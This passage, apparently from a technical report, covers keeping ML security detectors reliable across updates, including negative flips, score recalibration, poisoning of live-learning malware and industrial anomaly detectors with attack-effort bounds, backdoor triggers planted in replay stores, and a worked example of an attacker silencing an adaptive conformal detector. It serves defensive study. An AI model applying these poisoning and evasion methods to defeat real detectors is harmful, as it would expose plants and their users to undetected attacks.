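Some of the differences between methods are too small to matter. If the malware was spread evenly over time, each period had about 125 malicious test apps, so a 3% loss was about four apps. Averaging over many updates and five repetitions helps, but 3.2% and 3.4% are still effectively the same result. EWC and synaptic intelligence may have done no better than training on new data alone because their penalties were very low, at 0.001. The replay store was also small, at 200 apps, and enlarging it towards 1,000 cut regression by nearly half.

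### Training the new model to keep correct verdicts

Yan and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, devised positive-congruent training to reduce negative flips in image classifiers. It adds a penalty to the usual loss. For a detector with a single output score, the version that Ghiani and colleagues used is:

L = L_new + λ × Σᵢ (α + β × cᵢ) × ½ (sᵢ − sᵢ*)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the training data. For the i-th example, sᵢ is the new model's score before it is converted into a probability, and sᵢ* is the old model's score. The indicator cᵢ is 1 if the old model was right about the example and 0 if it was wrong. The constant α sets the penalty for any departure from the old scores, β sets an extra penalty where the old model was right, and λ sets the overall strength.

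Ghiani and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5. Suppose λ is 1, positive scores mean malicious, and the old model correctly gave a trojan a score of 2. If an update would change this score to −1, the squared difference is 9 and the penalty is (1 + 0.5) × 9/2 = 6.75. If the old model wrongly gave another trojan a score of −1 and the update would correct it to 2, the penalty is 1 × 9/2 = 4.5. The penalty therefore discourages the correction two thirds as strongly as it discourages the mistake.

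Setting α to zero would remove the penalty on corrections. But when Ghiani and colleagues varied the two constants, raising α reduced negative flips but also lowered the F1 score, while β mattered much less. Much of the method's effect in their tests therefore seems to come from staying close to the old model in general. Learning without forgetting also does this, and it had already halved regression on ELSA. Simply giving more weight to examples the old model got right works poorly. When Yan and colleagues tried this on two image datasets, it raised the negative flip rate on one of them from 7.8% to 11.1%.

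PCT cut regression on ELSA by about half or more for most methods. With the support vector machine and synaptic intelligence on APIGraph features, it reduced the malware lost per update from 6.44% to 1.87% and raised F1 from 82.1% to 85.2%. The improvement on TESSERACT was smaller. PCT reduced the loss from 2.92% to 1.75% for training on new data alone, and only from 2.83% to 2.51% for A-GEM.

PCT's harm to adaptation is clearest on apps from the current and future periods. On TESSERACT, PCT lowered the malware lost per update from 2.1% to 0.8%, but the detection rate fell from 70.8% to 61.9%. On ELSA, the larger neural network's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 63.9%. A slightly steadier detector doesn't justify catching nine or twelve points less malware. PCT also made alarms more precise, so lowering the alarm threshold might recover some of the lost detection. A comparison at the same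 false-alarm rate would settle this, but Ghiani and colleagues don't report one.

Training on all the data collected so far caught more malware on ELSA than PCT did, and lost about the same amount per update (1.16%). On TESSERACT, it lost only 0.54% and caught 92.3%, compared with 81.3% for PCT. A site that has kept its old data therefore has less need for the penalty, although updates will still make its detector miss some malware it used to catch.

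The gap is larger for the family classifier. With synaptic intelligence and replay, PCT raised average accuracy on AZ-Class from 72.5% to 78.1% and reduced negative flips from 9.8% to 7.4%. Training on all data reached 90.8%, with 1.5% negative flips. A negative flip in this test means the classifier names the wrong family, so a separate detector might still block the file.

Newer methods face the same trade-off. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to keep examples from old classes well away from the classifier's decision boundary, so that a small shift in the boundary doesn't change their predicted labels. This reduces negative flips on the old classes, but the model may then learn new classes less well.

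### Starting from the old model and averaging with it

Engineers can also reduce flips by starting from the old model instead of training a new one from scratch. Krisiloff added 100 decision trees to his existing model of 1,000 trees. This version made 113 new errors, compared with 246 for the fully retrained model, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 99.34%.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) found the same with neural networks that classify text. In one test, the networks sorted bank customers' questions into 77 types. A network trained from scratch on old and new questions had a negative flip rate of 3.0%. Training on the same questions but starting from the old model's parameters gave a rate of 1.6% and the same accuracy.

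They then averaged the two sets of parameters, a step called weight interpolation:

θ = a × θ_old + (1 − a) × θ_new

With a = 0 the averaged model is the new model, and with a = 1 it is the old one. On the bank questions, a value in between reduced negative flips to 0.8%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.5%. Engineers can try many values of a after training has finished, whereas changing the strength of a training penalty requires retraining. The averaged model also runs as fast as either original.

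Weight interpolation worked less well in a test that added a fourth topic to a news classifier. The averaged model had 3.6% negative flips, no better than the 3.5% of a model trained afresh. Averaging also usually gives poor accuracy if the new model was trained independently instead of starting from the old one. Schumann and colleagues didn't test malware, so FreeMOCA's mixed results on malware families are a better guide for detectors.

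### Resistance to adversarial examples can also regress

An updated model can keep every correct verdict on a test set and still be easier to fool than the old one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) studied seven image classifiers built to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. For each test image, an attack program searched for a change that would fool the classifier. A robustness negative flip was counted if the search failed against the old classifier but succeeded against the new one.

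Even when the new classifier was more resistant on average, about 2% to 6% of images became newly vulnerable. In one such update, the share of images that the attack could make the classifier mislabel fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 6.3% of images became newly vulnerable. If malware detectors behave the same way, as the researchers expect, an attacker could keep the variants that failed against the old detector and retry them all after each update.

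PCT made this problem worse, raising the rate of robustness negative flips over ten updates by an average of 11 percentage points compared with simply installing the new classifier. This is probably because PCT continued training on unaltered images, which can undo earlier training against attacks. The experiment didn't compare PCT with ordinary training on the same images, so it doesn't show whether the penalty itself did any harm.

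The researchers' remedy is robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT). At each step, RCAT alters the training images to make them as hard as possible for the current model, then trains the model to classify them correctly. One penalty keeps the model's outputs on these images close to those of the improved classifier that engineers want to install. A second penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the old classifier's wherever the old classifier was right.

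RCAT had a small benefit over plain replacement. On average, it reduced ordinary negative flips by one percentage point and robustness negative flips by 0.18 points, though it increased robustness negative flips in three of the ten updates. Angioni and colleagues also prove that, as the training data grow, such penalties don't prevent training from approaching the best model that meets the constraint. But the proof assumes that all examples come from one unchanging distribution, and a detector needs updates largely because the distribution changes.

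### Why signatures don't make up for lost detections

Most antivirus products combine a learned model with signatures of known malware, so a signature may still block a file that the new model misses. This works for exact copies, but Ghiani and colleagues point out that signatures can fail after slight modifications. The simplest signature is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, so changing a single byte changes the hash. Signatures that match a distinctive sequence of bytes tolerate more changes, but attackers can scramble or encrypt that sequence.

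New variants of long-lived Android malware families keep appearing, and the old model may have caught many of them before anyone wrote signatures for them. If the new model misses a known trojan, adding the trojan's hash to a blocklist fixes the test result, but its variants may still get through. Engineers should therefore test the new model on other members of the same family before considering the problem solved. Ghiani and colleagues measured the losses on apps held back from training, so the losses already show a weaker ability to recognise unfamiliar files.

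Malware signatures are even less useful as a backup for a detector that monitors an industrial process. An intruder who overfills a tank using valid commands may leave no malicious file to match, so signatures can't be relied on to catch the attack if an updated anomaly detector no longer flags the unusual water level.

### Thresholds and alert rules

Retraining a model usually changes the distribution of its scores, even if the model gets better at ranking attacks above normal events. *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences at Feedzai, whose models score card payments for banks that each choose their own threshold. A threshold of 0.9 might flag the riskiest 1% of payments with one version of a model and 5% with the next, giving the bank's analysts far more alerts than they can review. The same threshold could also flag only 0.1% and let fraud through. *Does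 Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* describes the same problem at Sift, another fraud-detection company, where new models improved detection but most customers' operations were sensitive to shifts in the scores.

A hypothetical waterworks has a detector that scores one set of readings every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. An engineer spends ten minutes on each alarm. The vendor supplies a better model, and the site keeps its old threshold of 0.80.

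| | Old model, threshold 0.80 | New model, threshold 0.80 | New model, threshold 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| False alarms a day | 3 | 58 | 3 |
| Time spent on them | 30 minutes | Nearly 10 hours | 30 minutes |
| Test attacks caught | 70% | 92% | 80% |

The new model catches more attacks than the old one at the same false-alarm rate. With the old threshold, though, its false alarms take up more than a working day.

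Correia and colleagues avoid changing every customer's threshold by converting the new scores to the old scale, a method called quantile mapping. In the waterworks example, 0.1% of normal readings score above 0.80 with the old model and above 0.93 with the new one, so the program converts a new score of 0.93 to 0.80. It matches scores this way at many other points and interpolates linearly between them. The conversion needs no labels and doesn't change the model's ranking of events.

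The mapping does need a lot of readings where alarms are rare. Correia and colleagues estimate the number as:

n ≈ z² (1 − r) / (δ² r)

Here r is the desired alarm rate, δ is the acceptable relative error in that rate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For r = 0.1% and δ = 10%, n is about 384,000. The waterworks would need 133 days of readings, and probably more, because readings taken 30 seconds apart are rarely independent. The wait is shorter if it can run both models on readings already stored in its historian.

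Alternatively, engineers could convert scores into probabilities, so that a score of 90 means a 90% chance of fraud or attack. Sift's *Models in Disguise* rejects this option because customers would still have to change their thresholds, and because fraud is so rare that the conversion might need too much labelled data. Most plants have even fewer recorded attacks.

Quantile mapping keeps the number of alarms steady, but the new model may raise them for different events, so the mapping does not prevent negative flips. It can also hide an attack if the program keeps recalculating it from live data, because a real rise in suspicious readings would then look like another change of scale. Sift similarly says that fraud scores should move when the true fraud rate changes. To avoid hiding attacks, engineers can calculate the mapping once, from the same archived readings for both models, and leave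 it fixed.

Some alert rules depend on more than a threshold. Krisiloff gives the example of a system that raises an alert if a web address scores above 0.9, or scores above 0.5 and is on an unreliable blocklist. If retraining raises the scores of all addresses ending in ".com", both thresholds may need adjusting.

Industrial detectors often require several suspicious readings in a row before they raise an alarm, so a new model can detect more of an attack's readings than the old one and still raise no alarm. Suppose a site's rule needs ten consecutive readings above the threshold, and an attack lasts for 40 readings. The old model misses the first ten and flags the other 30, so the alarm sounds at reading 20. The new model misses every tenth reading and flags the other 36. This raises the detection rate from 75% to 90%, but the model never flags more than nine readings in a row, so the alarm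 never sounds. Engineers therefore have to test the model together with the site's alert rules and count the alarms that reach an operator.

Automatic checks can detect some of these problems. *PersonaAgent* (2026) describes a payment-scoring system that halts a new release, or restores the previous one, if scores shift unexpectedly. Such a check would probably detect the waterworks' extra alarms, but it could miss the broken sequence of readings because the overall spread of scores might hardly change.

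### Data formats, timing and old equipment

A new model may also need data that the site can't supply. According to the joint guidance from CISA and its partners, many OT sites rely on older equipment without standardised data formats. Suppose a water company's new detector uses pump vibration, but half of the company's pumping stations have no vibration sensor. Replacing the missing readings with zeros would give the model inputs unlike those in its training data. Mismatched units can be just as damaging. If the model was trained on pressure in bar and a controller reports it in kilopascals, every value is 100 times too large.

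The network can also impose limits. In the guidance's hypothetical assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures, data collection must use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, and false alarms must be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them. The same requirements would suit an attack detector. An update that reads every sensor once a second instead of every 30 seconds would send 30 times as much data over the same links.

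Timing matters most when a detector is part of the control process. Suppose a controller runs on a 20-millisecond cycle, with five milliseconds free for checking a command. A model that takes two milliseconds fits, but a larger, more accurate one that takes 12 milliseconds would delay the command. If the detector only advises operators, the extra ten milliseconds are harmless. Moving the larger model to a cloud service would reduce the load on the controller, but according to the guidance, this can add transmission delays and new security risks.

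The guidance advises operators to test an AI system like any other new OT system, including for delays and compatibility with existing equipment, and to use test infrastructure before installing it in production if possible. For a detector, the test equipment should have the same processor, memory and data feed as the site. Running the old and new models side by side would preserve the old detections, but a controller with little spare memory may not have room for both. Engineers may have to compress the new model to fit it even on its own, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. Compression can change some verdicts, so they need to count negative flips on the compressed version.

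## Poisoning of a detector that learns from live data

Attackers can supply some of the data that a live-learning detector trains on. Anyone who can send requests to a web server can add examples to its detector's training data. An attacker who controls a level sensor at a waterworks can do the same with false readings. Neither needs access to the detector or the stored data. A static model could also score these inputs wrongly, but they would not change its parameters.

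Attackers can poison a static model by getting bad examples into its training data, but engineers can test the model before release, and the attacker then has to wait for the next one. When a model learns continuously, the attacker can try again with every new example, watch the result and adjust. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose and Lessard, 2025) cites earlier work showing that such attackers can be significantly more powerful than those who alter a fixed dataset once, and computes certified limits on the damage.

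### Poisoning, evasion and honest mistakes

In evasion, an attacker disguises an input so that the existing model misjudges it, whereas poisoning changes the model itself. The effect of poisoning can last after the attacker stops sending data, and an attack that would previously have raised an alarm may pass without disguise.

Honest mistakes also put wrong examples into the training data, as when an analyst mislabels a file or a detector trains on its own wrong verdict. An attacker can do harm with far fewer wrong examples by choosing which ones to corrupt. Random errors in 10% of the labels lowered the F1 score of Haque and colleagues' Android detector by only about two points. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden weakness in network intrusion detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001%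 of the training data, or ten flows in a million. The detectors still performed almost normally on clean traffic.

### How far an attacker can move a simple detector

An experiment shows what one attack achieved, but not that a cleverer one would fail. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, instead proved limits for one simple kind of detector. It represents each event, such as a web request, as a point x in a space with many dimensions. The detector stores a centre c, which is the average of its training points, and a fixed radius r. It raises an alarm if

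‖x − c‖ > r

If a point lies within the radius, the detector treats it as normal and learns from it. With a training window of fixed size n, the simplest update is

c_new = c + (x − c) / n

so each accepted point pulls the centre a small step towards itself.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a point A that lies outside the radius. Let a be the direction from the original centre c₀ to A, written as a vector of length one. After i attack points, the displacement of the centre is

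Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

This measures how far the centre has moved towards the attack, in radii. If A lies 1.2 radii from the original centre, the centre has to move 0.2 radii towards A before the detector accepts A.

Suppose the attacker supplies all the new data. An accepted point lies at most one radius from the centre, so with a fixed window of n points it moves the centre by at most 1/n of a radius. Moving the centre by D radii therefore takes at least n × D points, and the attacker's effort grows linearly with D.

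If the detector remembers all data, each new point counts for less than the one before. The displacement then can't exceed ln(1 + i/n), where n is the number of initial training points. To reach a displacement of D, the attacker needs at least

n × (e^D − 1)

points, so the effort grows exponentially. The table gives the minimum number of attack points for n = 1,000.

| Displacement sought | Fixed window | All data remembered |
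|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 |
| 0.5 radii | 500 | 649 |
| 2 radii | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,413 |

A detector with a fixed window also has to drop an old point for each new one. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the attack still progressed linearly when the detector dropped the point most similar to the new one, even though this keeps the remaining data varied. With many dimensions, the attack went faster than against the simple update above.

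An attacker usually supplies only some of the data. Let v be that share. On average, attack points push the centre forward by at most v/n radii per step, while normal points pull it back by (1 − v) × D/n. The two balance when

D = v / (1 − v)

The expected displacement stays below this value however long the attack lasts. If the attacker supplies 5% of the data, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii. To shift the centre by half a radius, the attacker would need to supply 0.5/1.5, or one third, of the data. The limit doesn't depend on the window size n, so a larger window only makes the attacker take longer to approach it.

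The proof assumes that the detector starts from clean data, that its radius never changes, and that the attacker can add points but not alter stored ones. It also assumes that normal points come independently from one unchanging distribution centred on c₀. It allows the attacker to know everything about the detector. The limit v/(1 − v) applies to the average displacement, so a single attack could exceed it somewhat, though the variation shrinks as the window and the number of steps grow.

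The 2012 journal version of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* also assumes, for simplicity, that the detector accepts every normal point throughout the attack. This is unrealistic because, as the centre moves, some normal points fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back.

Kloft and Laskov later drop this assumption and add a safety rule. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the system restores a safe earlier state and stops learning. With normal data spread symmetrically along the direction of attack, the limit on expected displacement becomes

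(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

For v = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053.

They tested the theory on web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 types of exploit. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the detector's boundary, so the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, far less than a third. For one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. At such short distances, keeping all data gives little protection, as the first row of the table shows.

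How hard it is for an attacker to supply 5.5% of the traffic depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov expect it to take exorbitant effort on a highly visible site. On a site with 2,000 legitimate requests a day, the attacker would need to send about 116 requests a day.

### Fast adaptation and resistance to manipulation

A detector that gives equal weight to all past data resists large shifts because old data outweigh new data, but this also makes it slow to adapt when normal behaviour changes. Suppose a waterworks adopts a new pumping schedule that produces different readings, still within the radius. With a window of 1,000 points, the centre gets 90% of the way to its new position after about 2,300 readings. With a window of 10,000, it needs about 23,000. An attacker who controls all the data also needs ten times as many points, so the larger window slows the attack and the legitimate adaptation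 equally. A detector that keeps all its data and already has a million readings would need nine million more to get 90% of the way.

The other protections have similar drawbacks. Learning only from accepted points stops an attacker from moving the centre in one jump, but if a new pump puts all normal readings outside the radius, the detector rejects them all and never adapts. A legitimate change can also raise the false-alarm rate, so the safety rule may stop learning when the detector needs to adapt. The limit of v/(1 − v) assumes that normal data don't change, and if they don't, the operator could use a static model instead.

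The limit also suits a web server better than a plant. A server has many clients, and one attacker may account for a small share of the requests. A compromised level sensor supplies a value in every set of readings, so the attacker's share is 100% while the sensor reports false values. The attacker's main obstacle is that the false level has to be consistent with the flows and pump states that uncompromised sensors report.

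### Two studies of industrial detectors

Moshe Kravchik and Asaf Shabtai tested how much this obstacle helps in two studies, the second with Battista Biggio. In both, the attacker controls a sensor and sends false values to the controller and the detector. If the sensor in a full tank reports a low level, for example, the controller could keep pumping until the tank overflows. The detector is an autoencoder that periodically retrains on recent readings that raised no alarm. The attacker knows its parameters and when it retrains. Poisoning succeeds if the final attack raises no alarm and the detector doesn't start raising alarms during normal operation.

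In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that the detector largely resisted poisoning. They tried to hide ten sensor attacks taken from the SWaT water-treatment recordings and couldn't hide any at full strength. When they weakened the attacks, they could hide four. Adding two related signals to the detector stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the last. They concluded that detectors of physical processes are harder to poison than, for example, malware detectors.

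The second study, by Kravchik and colleagues, reached a different result on the same testbed's data.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10, as recorded | 7, simulated |
| Source of the attack readings | The testbed under attack | Normal readings, altered to imitate the attacks |
| Signals in the detector | Two, then four in some tests | Three or four |
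| Normal range after scaling | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Outcome | No attack stayed hidden after the changes to the detector | All seven hidden in at least one setting |

The attack readings probably explain much of the difference. Many of the recorded attacks were extreme. In one, a water level read 1.8 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1. The simulated attacks changed a reading by no more than the width of the normal range, which makes them easier to pass off as normal. The researchers simulated the attacks because the recordings contain only the false values, and they could not reconstruct the true ones precisely enough.

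Extra signals explain less of the detector's resistance to poisoning than the first study suggested. In that study, the detector resisted poisoning for two attacks on the first tank once it used four signals: the tank's level, its inflow, a valve and a pump. The second study used the same four signals, and the poisoning worked. The model's set-up and scaling also differed between the studies, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

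The simulation isn't necessarily more realistic. Altering one sensor in a recording of normal operation leaves the other signals unchanged, whereas a real controller would have reacted to the false level. Both studies also gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector, and the poisoning data took too long to compute for real-time use. Even so, operators can't rely on the first study's reassuring result. They can't rely on a spare sensor either, because, as Kravchik and colleagues point out, an attacker may be able to take over both sensors.

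The second study tested three countermeasures. Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder and stopped many attempts, but too low a threshold causes false alarms. Making the detector examine longer stretches of readings increased the amount of poisoned data the attacker needed, but lowered the average F1 for detecting attacks by about two percentage points. The third countermeasure ran two detectors, one examining short stretches and the other long ones, and raised an alarm if either detector did. On artificial signals, the attacker needed eight poisoned samples to fool one detector and five to fool the other, but 62 to fool both.

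### Contaminated archives

An operator who turns off live learning and retrains from the plant's archive still has to trust the archive. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) mixed attack readings from SWaT into the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors. The added readings equaled 1% to 10% of the original training set. An attacker could cause this contamination by tampering with the records, and an engineer could cause it by exporting the wrong dates. The table shows four of the detectors.

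| Detector | Attacks missed, clean training | F1, clean training | Lowest F1 in any contaminated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor (compares a reading with its nearest neighbours) | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Sequence autoencoder | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Principal component analysis | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest (random decision trees) | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The most accurate detectors were often the most easily degraded by poisoning. The F1 of the local outlier factor fell to about 0.40 with only 1% contamination. The steadier detectors missed more attacks even without poisoning, so choosing one means detecting fewer attacks every day to protect against poisoning that may never happen.

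The collapse may be exaggerated for detectors that compare neighbouring readings. Ozbek and colleagues assigned readings to the training and test sets at random, so readings taken moments apart in the same attack could end up in both. After contamination, such a detector could match many test attacks to almost identical "normal" readings. A new attack at a plant would have fewer close matches in the archive.

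### Defences and their costs

An obvious defence for a public service is to limit how much the detector learns from any one source. *WAPP* (2026) tests this in a web application firewall, which blocks harmful requests before they reach a website. The firewall starts with no trusted data and learns from live traffic what a legitimate entry in each form field looks like.

Without defences, a rule learned from clean traffic for a username field blocked all ten test attacks. When the training data contained about two malicious requests alongside 990 legitimate ones, the rule let through 17% of the attacks on average. With about five malicious requests it let through half, and with ten, all of them. In a pilot test on a similar field, false alarms stayed at zero throughout, so Kloft and Laskov's safety rule would not have been triggered. Moving a detector's centre causes false alarms by leaving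 some normal points outside the radius, but making a firewall rule more permissive does not.

*WAPP* then adds filters and rates each combination with a resilience score, which falls as the learned rules let more attacks through. With no filter, the score was 53%. Requiring requests from at least 50 addresses raised it to 57%, as did requiring the traffic to be spread over 12 hours. A cap on requests per address had no effect. The most effective single filter allowed a special character only if it appeared in at least 90% of a field's entries. It raised the score to 74%. All seven filters together raised it to 90%.

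That strictness made the firewall unusable on some fields. With its default defences, no test attack got through even when 10% of the training traffic was malicious. But the firewall also rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and all 15 legitimate comments.

Delayed learning gives staff time to find an intrusion before the detector trains on it. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. The detector then lags behind real changes by the same amount, and a day's delay does not stop an intruder who stays hidden for three months from poisoning it. Engineers should also keep dated copies of the model and its training data. When they discover an intrusion, they can go back to a version from before it began and retrain without the data from the suspect period.

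Engineers can test each update against trusted reference data. The set should contain verified normal readings and confirmed attacks, and the live system should not be able to change it. Such a test would expose crude poisoning. When Ariffin and colleagues gave every example in a detector's replay store a wrong label, accuracy fell to about 0.5%. A subtler attack on the same store taught the detector to treat any flow with a hidden trigger as benign. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, yet in most tests at least 95% of the attack flows carrying the trigger went undetected. A reference set without the trigger can't reveal this. The attacker needs write access to the replay store, so restricting that access is a simple and effective precaution.

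Someone also has to verify the reference data, and replace them when the plant changes, because the test will start to reject good updates if the data are out of date.

Engineers can also try to filter out suspicious training examples, but this has worked poorly in recent tests. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) examines an attack that exploits the antivirus verdicts malware classifiers use as training labels. Against undefended classifiers trained on labels from 13 antivirus products, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average. None of six defences stopped it consistently, even though several discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, which can also remove useful data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports similarly poor protection for models that predict numbers, as many industrial detectors do. Those tests used general datasets rather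 than plant data.

Comparing the updated detector with another model can reveal changes that a filter misses. Spelter and colleagues look for shifts in behaviour relative to a baseline model made by distillation. A simpler baseline is an older version of the detector, trained before the suspect data arrived. It should be the oldest version that engineers still trust, because slow poisoning can change the detector only slightly with each update. If each weekly update changed the verdict on 1% of test events, a year of updates could change about half of them. Legitimate changes also add up, so the two models will disagree more each month even without an attacker, and analysts will have more disagreements to examine.

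## Statistical guarantees for a model that keeps changing

Testing an update on trusted reference data shows how the new model performs on those data, but operators also want to know how the detector will perform next month, perhaps after further updates. A formal guarantee is a proved statement about a model's behaviour that holds under stated assumptions. Statisticians have proved several that stay valid as the data or the model changes, but any of them can hold for a detector that misses the attack its operator most fears.

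### The four parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee specifies a property of the detector, the data on which the property holds, the probability that the guarantee fails, and the assumptions behind the proof.

Suppose engineers test a static detector on 300 attacks and it catches them all. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% would catch all 300 only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. In this guarantee, the property is the miss rate, the data are attacks from the same source as the 300, and the failure probability is 5%. The proof assumes that the attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that the detector never trained on them, and that the detector does not change after the test.

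If the 300 attacks came from a public archive, the guarantee covers only attacks like those in the archive. It also stops applying once the model is updated. Engineers can then repeat the test, but if they keep adjusting the model until it catches the same 300 attacks, they are in effect training on them, and the calculation no longer holds.

### Regret in online learning

In online learning, the detector gives a verdict on an event, receives the correct label, incurs a loss and updates itself. Its regret after T events is

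regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min_θ Σₜ ℓₜ(θ)

Here θₜ denotes the detector's parameters at event t, and ℓₜ is the loss on that event. The second sum is the total loss of the best fixed model, chosen after all the labels are known. If regret grows more slowly than T, the detector's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model or falls below it.

A classical algorithm, the exponentially weighted forecaster, runs m models side by side and averages their predictions. After each label, it multiplies each model's weight by e^(−λ × loss), so models that do badly count for less. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, builds on the standard bound for this algorithm:

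average loss ≤ (λL* + (ln m)/T) / (1 − e^(−λ))

L* is the average loss of the best of the m models, and λ sets how quickly the weights change. The loss has to lie between 0 and 1 and be convex, meaning that the loss of the average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. The table gives the bound for ten models, the best of which has an average loss of 15%.

| Events, T | Best choice of λ | Average loss is at most |
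|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 30.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 16.2% |
| 500,000 | 0.008 | 15.1% |

The bound assumes nothing about where the events come from, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every event. But it becomes informative only after thousands of labelled events. After 50 monthly updates, it would guarantee only that the average loss is no more than twice that of the best model.

The larger problem is that regret only compares the detector with the best candidate model, which may itself be poor. On a network with 10 million events a day and ten attacks, a model that calls everything normal has an average loss of one in a million. A detector with almost no regret could match it and miss all ten attacks. Engineers can rule out that model by assigning a far larger loss to a missed attack than to a false alarm. But if none of the ten candidates recognises a new attack on the plant's valves,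 missing it adds nothing to the detector's regret. Feng makes a similar criticism of methods that are measured against the best sequence of models instead of the best single model, since even the best sequence could be arbitrarily poor.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a range or set of plausible answers. It uses stored examples to decide how wide the range must be, much as Transcend uses them to decide which apps look too unusual to classify. The standard version guarantees that the range will contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee assumes that old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and drift breaks that assumption.

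Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dispense with it by correcting the range after every error. Suppose a detector predicts the next water level in a tank and raises an alarm if the measured level falls outside its range. The operator chooses a target error rate α. The program keeps a working rate αₜ, which sets the width of the range, and updates it after each reading:

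αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

If the reading fell outside the range, errₜ is 1, so αₜ falls and the next range is wider. Otherwise errₜ is 0 and the range narrows slightly. The step size γ sets how fast this happens. After T readings,

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

The proof first shows that αₜ stays bounded. If αₜ drops below 0, the range becomes infinite, so the next reading can't be an error and αₜ rises. If αₜ goes above 1, the range becomes empty, so the next reading must be an error and αₜ falls. So αₜ always stays within γ of the interval from 0 to 1. Since each error lowers αₜ by a fixed amount and each success raises it by a fixed amount, the number of errors also stays close to the target.

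The proof holds regardless of how the data arise. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 readings, the average error could still be 18 percentage points off target. Guaranteeing that the average is within one point takes 18,100 readings.

In their experiments, the method did better than the bound requires. When they predicted the volatility of share prices, a version with a fixed α failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed near 90% coverage. They show four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive version did well on all 12.

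The guarantee covers only the average over time, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the ordinary one. Gibbs and Candès need extra assumptions to bound the typical error at a single step, including that the distribution shifts little between steps.

An attack on the tank shows how a detector can meet its guaranteed average alarm rate while accepting almost every false reading. Suppose the target is 1%, γ is 0.005, and αₜ is at 1% when an attacker starts sending false levels more extreme than anything in the stored data. Each of the first three raises an alarm and lowers αₜ by 0.00495. αₜ is then below zero, so the detector accepts any level. Each accepted reading raises αₜ by only 0.00005, so it takes 97 readings to get back to zero. At one reading every 30 seconds, the attacker has nearly 50 minutes without an alarm. After that, about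 one false reading in 100 raises an alarm, which matches the guarantee. If the site's alert rule requires ten suspicious readings in a row, no alarm reaches an operator.

This detector gets its labels immediately because the "correct answer" is the next measured level, although here the attacker supplies it. A malware classifier has to wait until someone establishes whether each file was malicious, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed labels as an open problem. Because the error rate is an average over all files, the classifier can also meet its target while misjudging every attack, if attacks are rare. Engineers could run a separate correction for attacks alone, but then T is only the number of labelled attacks. With 20 labelled attacks a year and a target miss rate of 10%, it would take about 900 years to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. A larger step size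 shortens the wait but makes the detector swing between accepting too much and too little.

### Watching a deployed model continuously

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and aims to guarantee reliable warnings when it gets worse. Repeated testing makes this difficult. If engineers test a detector that has not got worse every week on fresh data, with a 5% chance of a false warning each time, the chance of at least one false warning in a year is 93%. Dividing the 5% among all the planned tests fixes this but makes each test much less sensitive.

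Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve the problem with a confidence bound that is valid at every moment simultaneously. Before deployment, engineers use labelled data to calculate an upper bound U on the model's normal error rate. As labels arrive in service, the program keeps recalculating a lower bound Lₜ on the current error rate. It issues a warning if

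Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. If the true error rate never rises by more than ε, the probability of ever issuing a warning is at most δ, however long the monitoring lasts. The method needs a loss with fixed upper and lower limits, and independent observations. The distribution may keep drifting.

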